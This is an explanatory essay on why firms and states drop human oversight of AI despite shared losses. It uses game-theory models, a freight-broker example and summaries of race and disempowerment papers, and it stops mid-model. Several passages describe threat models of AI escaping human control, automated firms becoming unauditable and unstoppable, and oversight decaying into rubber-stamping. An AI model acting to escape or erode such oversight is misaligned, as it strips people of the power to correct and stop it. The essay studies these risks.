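# Why competitors drop human oversight of AI when all would gain from keeping it, and what could stop them

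## What does an actor gain by dropping human oversight, and what does everyone lose?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can understand, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does, and have the time and authority to do so. Oversight costs money and slows work down, so a company, army or government that gives it up can gain on rivals that keep it. If the rivals then give it up as well, much of the advantage disappears, and people end up with less say over their economy and their state. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than if they had cooperated.

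Suppose two freight brokers use AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, to quote prices to customers and book trucks. At the first broker, an employee reads and approves every booking before it goes out. The second broker used to do the same but has removed this step. If each handles 1,200 bookings a day and an approval takes two minutes, the first broker pays for 40 hours of reading a day, which is five full-time staff. At busy moments, its customers may wait half an hour for a quote that the agent had ready in seconds. The second broker answers immediately, even at night, and can charge a little less, so customers gradually move to it. A manager there removed the approval step to get rid of a queue, and nobody decided that people should lose control of the freight business.

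Many arrangements fall between those of these two brokers. A firm can have staff approve only the unusual or expensive bookings. It can let the agents act without asking while a person watches and can stop them. People who write about weapons call this having a human "on the loop" instead of "in the loop". The firm can also have someone read a sample of the records a week later, after the trucks have arrived, or have nobody check at all.

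A firm's organisation chart is a poor guide to where it sits on this range. If the first broker's business grew tenfold and it kept the same five reviewers, they would have twelve seconds for each booking and would mostly click "approve". In this way, a firm can gradually end up with nominal oversight, where a person is formally in charge but in practice approves whatever the system proposes, without removing any step from its review process.

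Human agency is broader than oversight. It is people's collective power to steer the institutions they live under, such as firms, markets and governments. Most of the problem arises because a single broker can keep or drop oversight of its own AI agents but can't keep or lose human agency by itself.

### What the firm itself gains and loses

The second broker saves five salaries and answers faster. It also grows more easily, because it can double its business by renting more computing power, while the first broker has to hire and train five more reviewers. And it can deal quickly with other automated firms, since neither side has to wait for a person.

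In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) analyse how people could lose influence over society as AI replaces them in many small steps. They add that the two brokers face different legal costs. An employer owes its staff minimum wages, safe conditions and social security contributions, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs. They expect companies that maintain strict human oversight to fall well behind companies that don't, possibly until they cannot compete at all. They see similar pressure on states, because a country that relies on people for defence or regulation may fall behind one that hands more of the work to AI. These predictions rest on reasoning about ordinary incentives, not on measurements of firms that have made the switch.

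Dropping human oversight feels like success to the people who choose it. According to *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary of the argument published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the first adopters of AI succeed, which encourages competitors to follow.

A firm that drops oversight also bears losses itself, and even a selfish firm will take those seriously. Suppose the first broker's reviewers cost $300 a day each, $1,500 in all, and that a badly wrong booking costs $1,500 to put right. If the reviewers catch every such mistake, they pay for themselves as long as the agents get more than one in 1,200 bookings badly wrong (leaving aside the business lost to delay). A broker also has a reason to keep someone reading the bookings if it expects a court to make it pay for a spoiled load of vaccines, or if it would lose customers who couldn't reach a person.

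A broker with an error-prone agent therefore has a self-interested reason to keep a fair amount of oversight. That reason rests largely on the error rate, so it weakens as the AI gets better. At one bad mistake in 12,000 bookings, the same five reviewers save the broker $150 a day and still cost $1,500.

Some of the damage also falls on people outside the firm. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, describes the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from various companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. People later stepped in and reversed the damage. The paper uses the crash to illustrate harm for which no one in particular is responsible. A firm has little financial reason to prevent harm that nobody will trace back to it.

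### What everyone loses

Fewer accidents would not solve the whole problem, though, because the first broker's reviewers could do more than catch mistakes. They could refuse to book a load that looked illegal, tell a reporter about it, or go on strike. The broker needed them, so it had to take some account of what they wanted.

Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on this kind of need. Payment for labour has made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work, and firms grow, ship and roast coffee because people with wages buy it. The economy can serve people without anyone designing it to, because people both do the work and buy the products.

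Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they need most citizens to obey most laws without being forced. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security services with people, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the influence people exert on purpose, by voting, boycotting or striking, from the influence they have because institutions cannot run without them, and suspect that the second matters more. States that live on oil revenue partly show what losing this second kind of influence would look like. These states depend less on their citizens, and citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics.

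An AI that never made a mistake would weaken this second kind of influence just as much as one that made many, and probably more, since firms and governments would adopt it sooner. So fewer errors weaken each actor's private reason for keeping people involved, but not the reason everyone shares.

The argument extrapolates a long way, from one broker's approval queue to the fate of democracy. Five reviewers are a tiny part of what makes an economy depend on people. Oversight and economic need are also separate sources of human agency, since a society could keep a human signature on every booking while needing almost no human work, though automation tends to remove both together. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the influence people have because they are needed is hard to appreciate, as nobody has ever seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody has measured how much harm losing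 it would do.

People can also lose influence while getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future in which people have plenty to spend but steer less and less of what the economy does. Someone who cares only about income might see no loss there, and 80,000 Hours lists, among the objections to worrying about gradual disempowerment, that the outcome could be good or nearly as good as the alternatives. The claim that everybody loses therefore assumes that people want to keep the power to change course, even when things are going well. That assumption seems safe on both a medium-term and a long-term view.

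### Hockey helmets and free riders

The link between private gain and shared loss is older than AI, and a well-known example comes from ice hockey. In 1969 a stick blow to the head badly injured Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. When *Newsweek* asked why players still didn't wear helmets, one answered that it was foolish not to, but "I don't—because the other guys don't." The player added that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and "nobody would mind". The economist Thomas Schelling opened his essay *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* with this episode (Schelling, 1973). He also quoted Don Awrey, another player, who was so shaken by Green's injury that he said he would start wearing a helmet. Schelling noted that Awrey did not wear one.

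A columnist in the Taipei Times (2005) wrote that players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret, but gave no source for the ballots. The columnist explained that a player without a helmet may see and hear a little better, which raises the team's odds of winning. Once the opponents take their helmets off too, the odds return to where they were and everyone runs a greater risk of injury. The advantage is a positional gain, meaning that it comes only from being ahead of rivals and disappears when everyone makes the same move.

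Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The players are whoever makes the choices, whether skaters, freight brokers or governments. A player's payoff is how good the result is for that player overall. A choice is dominant if it gives a player the best payoff whatever the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. If playing without a helmet is dominant, then a league where nobody wears one is an equilibrium. Schelling called this kind of equilibrium inefficient because all the players could do better by making the opposite choice together. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example.

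Schelling attributed the problem to externalities, the effects of one player's choice on other players' payoffs. The second freight broker's decision has at least two. It takes customers from the first broker and slightly reduces how much the economy depends on people. Neither effect appears as a cost in the second broker's accounts.

He also observed that a player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet the league requires. In the same way, investors may see one company's approval step as a failure to keep up, but they would have no reason to if every company had to have one.

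In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) asked why groups so often fail to pursue an interest that all their members share. He started with firms in a competitive industry, which all want a high price for their product. But each firm is too small to affect the price noticeably, so it produces more as long as another unit brings in more than it costs. Together, the firms push down both the price and their profits. A firm that foresaw this and held back would do even worse, since the price would fall anyway and it would have less to sell.

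Olson explained that the high price is a public good for the industry, because if one firm enjoys it, nobody can feasibly keep the others from enjoying it too. Human agency has the same feature. The owners and staff of a fully automated broker still live in a society that answers to people, for as long as there is one, and they get that benefit without paying for any reviewers. This is free riding, which means sharing in a good while others pay for it. A broker could adapt the reasoning in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* as follows. If the other brokers keep people in charge, I benefit whether or not I do. If they don't, my five reviewers won't make the difference. Either way, I am better off without them. If every broker reasons like this, there is strictly speaking no free riding, because no broker is helping to produce the shared benefit.

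The problem remains even when everyone agrees on the goal. Olson argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common interest, even if they all want the same thing, unless someone compels them or separately rewards them for contributing. He pointed out that no major state in modern history has been able to support itself on voluntary contributions, although patriotism is a powerful motive and nearly everyone benefits from law and order. An industry cannot easily solve the problem by asking the government for a rule, because lobbying takes time and money and each firm would rather the others did it. Brokers who all wanted a law requiring human approval could therefore fail to get one for the same reason they failed to keep human approval voluntarily.

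Olson exempted small groups, whose members may voluntarily do something for their common interest, though usually less than would be best for them all. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so they might manage some restraint. Far more firms, ministries and military units decide whether to keep people in their own procedures, so Olson's pessimism applies more strongly to them.

His assumption that people act from self-interest can be challenged. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented groups that successfully managed shared natural resources without state regulation or private ownership. People also care about behaving decently and about their reputations, though experiments suggest that reputation motivates them less as groups grow. But they dislike being taken for suckers, which can make them refuse to contribute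 even when contributing would benefit them.

Brokers differ from hockey players in a more basic way. When every broker removes its reviewers, freight gets cheaper, and customers keep that benefit even after the brokers' advantages over one another have cancelled out. Hockey players gain nothing comparable when they all take off their helmets, since nobody wins more games. Because only part of the brokers' gain is positional, all would be better off keeping oversight only if the shared loss from dropping it outweighs the saving. The helmet example doesn't include that tradeoff.

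### How the idea reached AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this kind of reasoning to future minds in his 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution". He imagined a world in which beings that spend time and resources on things people value, such as play and art, compete with beings that spend everything on competing. The second group multiplies, and evolution gradually eliminates what made the first group's lives worth having. Bostrom thought that under some conditions only global coordination could prevent this.

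Ten years later, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the pattern a popular name in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). The essay describes "multipolar traps", in which competitors striving for one thing get the chance to sacrifice some other value for more of it. Those who make the sacrifice pull ahead, and the rest have to copy them or drop out. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, on the blog Nintil, replies that the essay seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that lowering the figure to 95% would leave much more room for niceness to win. That is a fair point about people, but it helps less where a firm that acts on its scruples goes bankrupt.

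Critch and Russell apply the argument to companies in a story they call the "production web". The story is about businesses that use AI, whereas much of the formal work on AI competition is about developers racing to build it. In the story, several technology firms sell software that helps managers run a company. Managers find that it can do nearly all their work, and it spreads through almost every industry, sometimes replacing chief executives. Companies closer to full automation work faster and handle more deals. A few companies insist on keeping human workers integral to their operations, and their prices become uncompetitive. Eventually, almost every company has either automated fully or closed.

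Life improves for a while, as goods get cheaper and many of the people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay. Meanwhile, automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and a few other industries begin to supply one another, until together they need nothing from anyone else. Auditors can't follow this activity because it leaves no records a person could read. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down without great hardship, if at all. In the worst version, the companies then use up the farmland, water and air that people need to live.

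The story is fiction, and its later stages rest on several assumptions a sceptic could reject, including that governments would go so long without intervening. The early stages assume much less. Critch and Russell attribute them to two competitive pressures. Companies automate internally to work faster, and they prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals also close faster.

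Automated companies prefer automated partners, a pressure with no counterpart in hockey. If a manufacturer's software and a trucking company's software can settle a load in four seconds, a broker that needs half an hour never gets to bid. A broker that keeps its human reviewers loses little of this business while most manufacturers and truckers still have people answering the phone, because they are slow too. Once most of them have automated, the broker could lose nearly all of it.

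## Is it a prisoner's dilemma or some other game?

Writers on AI competition often call it a prisoner's dilemma, and the freight brokers' problem looks like one. Whether it is one depends on a few things, such as how much a firm gains by getting ahead of its rivals and who bears the damage.

The remedy depends on which game the brokers are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, a broker does best by getting rid of its human reviewers even if it is certain its rivals will keep theirs, so somebody has to change its payoffs, for example with a fine. In an assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, a broker does best by keeping oversight if the others keep it and dropping it if they drop it. Letting the broker see its rivals' reviewers at work may then be enough to get it to keep its own.

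### Ten firms

Suppose ten competing firms each choose whether to keep or drop human oversight of their AI. Each firm that keeps oversight adds 1 to every firm's payoff, including its own, which represents the benefit of living in an economy that people still steer. Competition also shifts payoffs from firms that keep oversight to firms that drop it, because the firms that drop it take some of the others' customers. A firm that keeps oversight loses 4 times the fraction of its nine rivals that have dropped it, and a firm that drops oversight gains 4 times the fraction of its nine rivals that have kept it. The numbers are illustrative and have no unit.

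If all ten firms keep oversight, each gets 10. If only one drops it, that firm still gets 9 from the others' oversight, plus 4 in customers, for a total of 13. If all ten drop it, each gets 0. If only one keeps it, that firm gets 1 from its own oversight and loses 4 to its rivals, for a total of −3.

| Rivals that keep oversight | Payoff from keeping | Payoff from dropping |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 13 |
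| 6 | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| 0 | −3 | 0 |

In every row, a firm's payoff is 3 higher if it drops oversight. In general, if *k* of its nine rivals keep oversight, the firm gets *k* + 1 − 4(9 − *k*)/9 by keeping it and *k* + 4*k*/9 by dropping it, and the difference is 3 for any *k*. Dropping oversight improves the firm's competitive position by 4, partly by winning customers from firms that keep it and partly by no longer losing customers to firms that have dropped it. The firm loses only the 1 that its own oversight added to its payoff. Dropping is therefore the dominant strategy, so all ten firms drop oversight and get 0 each, when they could have had 10 each by all keeping it.

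The 4 is a positional gain, which firms that drop oversight win entirely at the expense of those that keep it. Competition therefore adds nothing to the total, which is always ten times the number of firms that keep oversight. When one firm drops oversight, it gains 3 and its rivals lose a combined 13.

The dilemma gets slightly worse with more firms, as Olson's argument about large groups would suggest. If a thousand firms together produced the same benefit of 10, each would contribute 0.01 of it, and a firm that dropped oversight would gain 3.99.

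### Changing one assumption at a time

The example leaves out accidents. If a firm without oversight has accidents that cost it 5, it loses 2 by dropping oversight instead of gaining 3, so each firm keeps oversight whatever its rivals do. The same is true for any accident cost above 3. Game theorists call this game harmony. It has no collective action problem because self-interest is enough to make firms keep oversight. The freight broker with error-prone agents may well be in this situation. As their AI makes fewer mistakes, competitors can move from harmony into a prisoner's dilemma.

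The accidents have to hurt the firm that causes them. If the same damage of 5 is spread equally across all ten firms, the firm that dropped oversight bears only 0.5 of it and still gains 2.5 by dropping. If all ten drop, each suffers damage of 5 in total and ends up at −5. That is much worse than in the original example, but each firm's gain from dropping is only 0.5 smaller.

With the original numbers, the game becomes an assurance game if the shared benefit requires every firm to keep oversight. Each firm then gets 10 from it if all ten keep oversight, and nothing if even one drops it. Protection against a computer worm works a bit like this when one careless firm can let the worm into a network that they all use. A firm that drops oversight alone gets only the 4 it takes from its rivals, instead of the 10 it would get by keeping oversight. But once any rival has dropped oversight, the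 shared benefit is gone, and a firm gets 4 more by dropping oversight than by keeping it. So there are two equilibria, one in which all ten keep oversight and one in which all ten drop it.

A firm in this game gains 6 from keeping oversight if all nine rivals keep it too, and loses 4 otherwise, so it should keep oversight if it thinks the chance that all nine will is above 40%. Even if each rival independently has a 90% chance of keeping oversight, the chance that all nine do is about 39%, which is just too low. With a single rival, the firm would only need to think that rival more than 40% likely to keep oversight. Many models of AI races have only two players, which makes assurance look easier than it would be in a crowded market.

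Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The original example becomes a game of chicken if we add a disaster that costs every firm 20 when all ten have dropped oversight, and that people at any one firm could prevent, perhaps by noticing that the market was behaving erratically and halting trade. If the other nine have dropped oversight, the tenth firm prefers to keep its people, since −3 is better than −20. If at least one rival has kept its people, a firm still gains 3 by dropping oversight. In equilibrium exactly one firm keeps oversight, and each firm would prefer it to be another. The danger is that all ten wait too long for another to give way.

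In a deadlock, each firm does better by dropping oversight whatever its rivals do, and all of them prefer everyone dropping it to everyone keeping it. In the original example, a firm gains from dropping oversight only by taking customers. Real firms also save wages, and they keep that saving when their rivals drop oversight too. If the saving is worth 8 to each firm, each gets 8 when all drop oversight and 10 when all keep it, so they are still in a prisoner's dilemma. If the saving is worth 12, the game is a deadlock, and an agreement to keep oversight would make every firm worse off.

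Someone who prefers cheaper goods to human control of AI believes that society is in deadlock. But the payoffs in the example are only those of the ten firms, and the public could lose a great deal from a deadlock that suits all ten.

### The case for the dilemma

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work that people do. They model two rival economies, each of which wants security, defined as

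U = own capability − ψ × rival's capability.

In the paper, ψ (psi) measures rivalry, or how much an actor minds its opponent's strength. The paper assumes that making AI safer slows the growth of its capability. An economy that slows down alone then becomes less secure relative to a rival that carries on, so both cut safety to the lowest level they can live with. The paper applies the same reasoning to competing AI companies. It justifies putting capability first on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while harm from misaligned AI (AI that pursues ends people didn't intend) is a future one.

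The formula alone doesn't guarantee a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each economy reaches a capability of 6 if it is careful and 10 if it rushes. If ψ is 1.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each gets −3 if both are careful and −5 if both rush, but one that rushes alone gets 1 and leaves the other with −9. With ψ at 0.5, the game is deadlock, because each gets 3 if both are careful and 5 if both rush. Catalini and colleagues require only that ψ be greater than 0. If it is 1 or less, the shared loss has to come from misaligned AI. The actors' utility has no term for that loss, so they rush because rushing has no downside for them in the model.

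The same paper makes a better argument about firms that use AI. Their situation resembles the freight brokers' more closely than a race to build AI does. Each firm decides how much to spend on checking its agents' work by weighing that expense against the part of the damage from unchecked work that it will have to pay for itself, which Catalini and colleagues call the priced liability wedge. As the wedge approaches zero, spending on checks falls to the minimum. Spending also falls as the agents become better aligned, because unchecked work then does less damage. The argument assumes only an ordinary externality, not that firms want to dominate one another, though it too is theory rather than a measurement of what firms spend.

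Others argue for something like the dilemma because they think the prize is too big to leave to a rival. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, quotes two of them before disagreeing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that arms control around superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be extremely unstable, because a country that fell months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash argued that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because a country can build a bomb without using it, while building AGI is the same action as "firing" it, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence could work only if the probability of doom from AI were well above 50%.

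### The case for the assurance game

The blog post includes a short calculation in reply to Ash. Suppose winning the race is worth *W*, losing control of the AI is worth −*D*, and neither side building is worth 0. A side that builds alone with a probability *p* of losing control has an expected payoff of (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. That is better than neither side building only if *p* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If *D* equals *W*, the threshold is 50%, which is where Ash's figure comes from. If *D* is nine times *W*, the threshold is 10%. Above the threshold, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does.

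This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival. That matters only to a side that expects the rival to build.

One reader commented that leaders are individuals, and that superintelligence could let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. For such a leader, *W* would be enormous and the threshold much higher. The calculation is sound, but its result depends on the preferences of whoever makes the decision.

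Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, conclude that a race between states to build superintelligence is the same game. They base this on the dangers a state would create for itself by racing, and they accept their opponents' premise that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would then have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. If the builder lost control of the system, it would face an adversary stronger than the armies of superpowers. Even if the builder kept control, the few people in charge would have the means to overthrow their own democracy.

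They illustrate the result with an example in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will.

In another example from the same paper, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that wants only to avoid the worst outcome will build, because the 10% risk of losing control is smaller than the 20% risk that China builds one. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

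In one of the paper's two illustrations, a state must be 11% sure that its rival will cooperate, and in the other, 90% sure. The 90% figure leaves out the harms from war and the concentration of power. Including them would make racing look worse and lower that threshold. The confidence a state needs in an assurance game depends almost entirely on how large those harms are.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from the payoffs an advocate of racing would assign and revises them in steps. It uses the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

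| Argument added | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the advocate's view) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning brings less power | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| Cooperation brings more benefit | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game |

Much of the paper is about the danger of racing, but that danger doesn't change the game, because it lowers only the payoff when both sides race. (The paper could also have lowered the payoff for racing alone, since an uncontrolled AI would presumably harm its builder even if nobody else were racing.) The paper also argues that winning might not bring complete dominance, because a rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres, and a small lead may not be enough. If so, racing alone is no better than mutual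 restraint. Even then, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the other side races.

The race is clearly an assurance game only because of the benefits of cooperation, such as joint work on safety techniques and on preventing misuse. A competitor who expects little from such work could accept the rest of the paper and still have a reason to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on what an actor should do if its opponent will race regardless. They consider that case unrealistic, since no actor is bound to race and an actor that starts racing makes its opponent more likely to follow.

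### How much of the harm comes back, and when

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model in which either game is possible, despite the title. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents catastrophic risk.

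Accelerating alone therefore gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and costs it *c*. If the gain is larger than the cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is larger, they are in an assurance game, which has two equilibria: both hold to the baseline, or both accelerate. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 16, so a cost of 10 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 30 produces an assurance game.

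The model assumes that each country bears the whole of *c*, whichever of them caused it. This is reasonable for a superintelligence that escapes everybody's control. Several other race models share the assumption, including *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding such risks could create conditions for cooperation. But Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limits that one country may be better than another at pushing the risk onto others. If a country could escape slightly more than half of the 30, accelerating would again be its best choice whatever the rival does.

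The people who decide for a country may also have different interests from its citizens. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power as a harm to the state that wins the race, and it would harm nearly all of that state's citizens. But the officials or executives who expect to hold that power may see it as a reason to go ahead. The harm deters a government only if the people deciding don't stand to benefit from it.

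Delay has a similar effect. If the harm of 30 came twenty years after the gain, and the country discounted the future at 5% a year, it would count as about 11 today. That is less than 16, so the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. This is probably the best defence of Catalini and colleagues' view. A leader who fears losing to a rival next year and losing control of AI in two decades could behave much as their formula predicts, even though it leaves out the harm. The defence is weaker if AI improves fast enough to bring the two dangers close together in time.

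Actors also have to believe in the harm. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* about states considering a moratorium on superintelligence. States act on how much harm they think losing control would do, and the true harm affects their choices only through that belief. One sceptic can be enough to make cooperation fail in an assurance game. In the numerical example, suppose one country puts the harm at 30 and its rival puts it at 10. The rival accelerates regardless, and the worried country then does best by accelerating too, since it expects the harm of 30 either way.

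Recent statements show what AI companies and their staff believe, or at least what they are willing to sign. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that a slowdown may be needed and that no company can risk slowing down alone.

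Anthropic has said that pausing alone would change who leads the field without creating the wider deliberation it thinks necessary, according to Quartz (2026). An article from the Council on Foreign Relations quotes the company as saying that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to agree to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

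A player in an assurance game would say, "We will stop if they do, and if we can check." But a player in a prisoner's dilemma has good reason to say it too, since it would also prefer that everyone stop than that everyone continue. The hockey player who played without a helmet, for example, expected nobody to mind a helmet rule. Telling the games apart requires knowing what a company would do if its rivals had verifiably stopped and nobody could punish it for continuing. The statements are also about how fast companies build AI, so a company could support a slowdown and still remove people from its own decisions.

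### When control slips away slowly

The arguments for the assurance game rely on harms that would hit the racer hard, such as an attack by a nuclear-armed rival or a superintelligence out of control. A freight broker that cuts five reviewers risks neither. Its AI agents may spoil some loads, and it will pay for part of the damage. It also bears a tiny share of the harm from the slow loss of human agency, but that harm arrives over many years and is caused mostly by other firms.

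The harms also build up differently. One uncontrolled superintelligence could ruin everybody, so each developer's restraint matters a great deal to itself as well as to others. Human agency probably declines a little with each firm that stops needing people, much as the shared benefit in the original ten-firm example falls by 1 each time.

Advocates of the assurance reading don't claim otherwise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list a gradual, individually voluntary transfer of power to AI as a separate catastrophic risk, which could occur even if every system did what its users wanted. Katzke and Futerman limit their optimism to superintelligence projects. They expect arms control to fail for AI in general, which includes a broker's booking agent, because AI's military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable and it will spread through both.

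Governments may be a partial exception. A state that hands its army to AI without keeping a way to stop it could be the first victim if something goes wrong, so it bears much more of the harm than a broker does. It is also less likely to overlook the danger, since states have long guarded against coups and mutinies. But a ruler may welcome an army that can't refuse orders, and citizens would bear most of the resulting harm.

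Slow loss can also produce an assurance game in another way, if automated companies prefer automated partners, as they do in the production web that Critch and Russell describe. Suppose the ten firms trade with one another, and dropping human approval speeds up only deals with firms that have dropped it too. In place of the customers won and lost in the original example, each firm that drops approval gains 4 times the share of its rivals that have also dropped it. A firm that drops it alone now gets 9, instead of the 10 it would get by keeping it, so no firm wants to go first. If all ten drop it, each gets 4, and a firm that went back to human approval would get 1.

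Once three firms have automated, the rest follow. With two rivals already automated, a firm that drops oversight gains 0.9 from faster deals and loses 1, so it keeps its reviewers. With three, it gains 1.3 and still loses 1, so it lets them go. Three is still enough in a market of a thousand such firms, because each firm's own contribution to the shared benefit shrinks along with the business that any one automated partner can offer.

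## What do models and experiments show about when competitors cut safeguards?

In the games so far, each competitor decides once whether to keep its safeguards or drop them. Real competitors can cut safeguards gradually, watch one another and change their minds. Several formal models allow for some of this, and one experiment paid people to compete in a race. Most of this work concerns races to build AI and treats a disaster as the penalty for carelessness, which limits how far the results apply to human oversight.

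### How much safety a team gives up to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

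Take two teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. Suppose both choose safety *s*, and one of them then shaves off a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, because it gets *s* on average if it wins and *s*(1 − *e*) if its rival does. So it gains *εse*/*µ*. But half the time it would have won anyway, and in those cases it has only made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/2. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

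*se*/*µ* = 1/2, so *s* = *µ*/(2*e*), up to a maximum of 1.

If *µ* and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and there is a 50% chance of disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed fully safe.

A higher *µ* means that capability counts for more relative to skimping on safety. When *µ* is 1, the largest possible gap in capability is worth as much as dropping every precaution. When it is 2 or above, these two teams would take no risks.

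With *n* teams, the cost of shaving safety falls to *ε*/*n*, since each team is less likely to be the one whose AI gets built. Safety falls to *µ*/(*en*). What the teams know also matters. With *µ* at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
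| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger in every row. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from a close race. If the leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. It gains from doing so only if *s* − Δ is more than the *s*(1 − *e*) it would get by losing. The leader can therefore set its safety no higher than Δ/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.1, that limit is 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%.

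Adding teams nearly always raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. With enmity at 1 and *µ* at 8, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 2.1% to 1.6%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The percentages don't apply to the brokers because a freight market has no single winner whose caution decides the outcome. The incentives behind the percentages may still apply, since a broker also has more reason to cut safeguards if doing so gives it a bigger lead, if losing to a rival hurts it more, or if it is one of many and its own care makes little difference.

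### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

The teams in that model move only once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can continuously adjust their speed, from a complete pause to a full race. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or society's preparations, rises at a steady rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

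The firms can cooperate through a strategy called pacing. When tied, they race while they are below the threshold, since that is safe, and once they reach it, they advance only as fast as it rises. If they are somewhat above it, they pause until it catches up. If they are very far above it, they race, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and they would be in danger the whole time anyway. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up. The leader may wait right away, advance further before waiting, or never wait.

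Whether pacing can last depends on three rates. A firm developing at full speed raises its own profit at rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. The threshold rises at a fraction *g* of full speed. In the simplest version, the yearly risk of disaster is the same at any distance above the threshold, and the two cutoffs that matter are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*.

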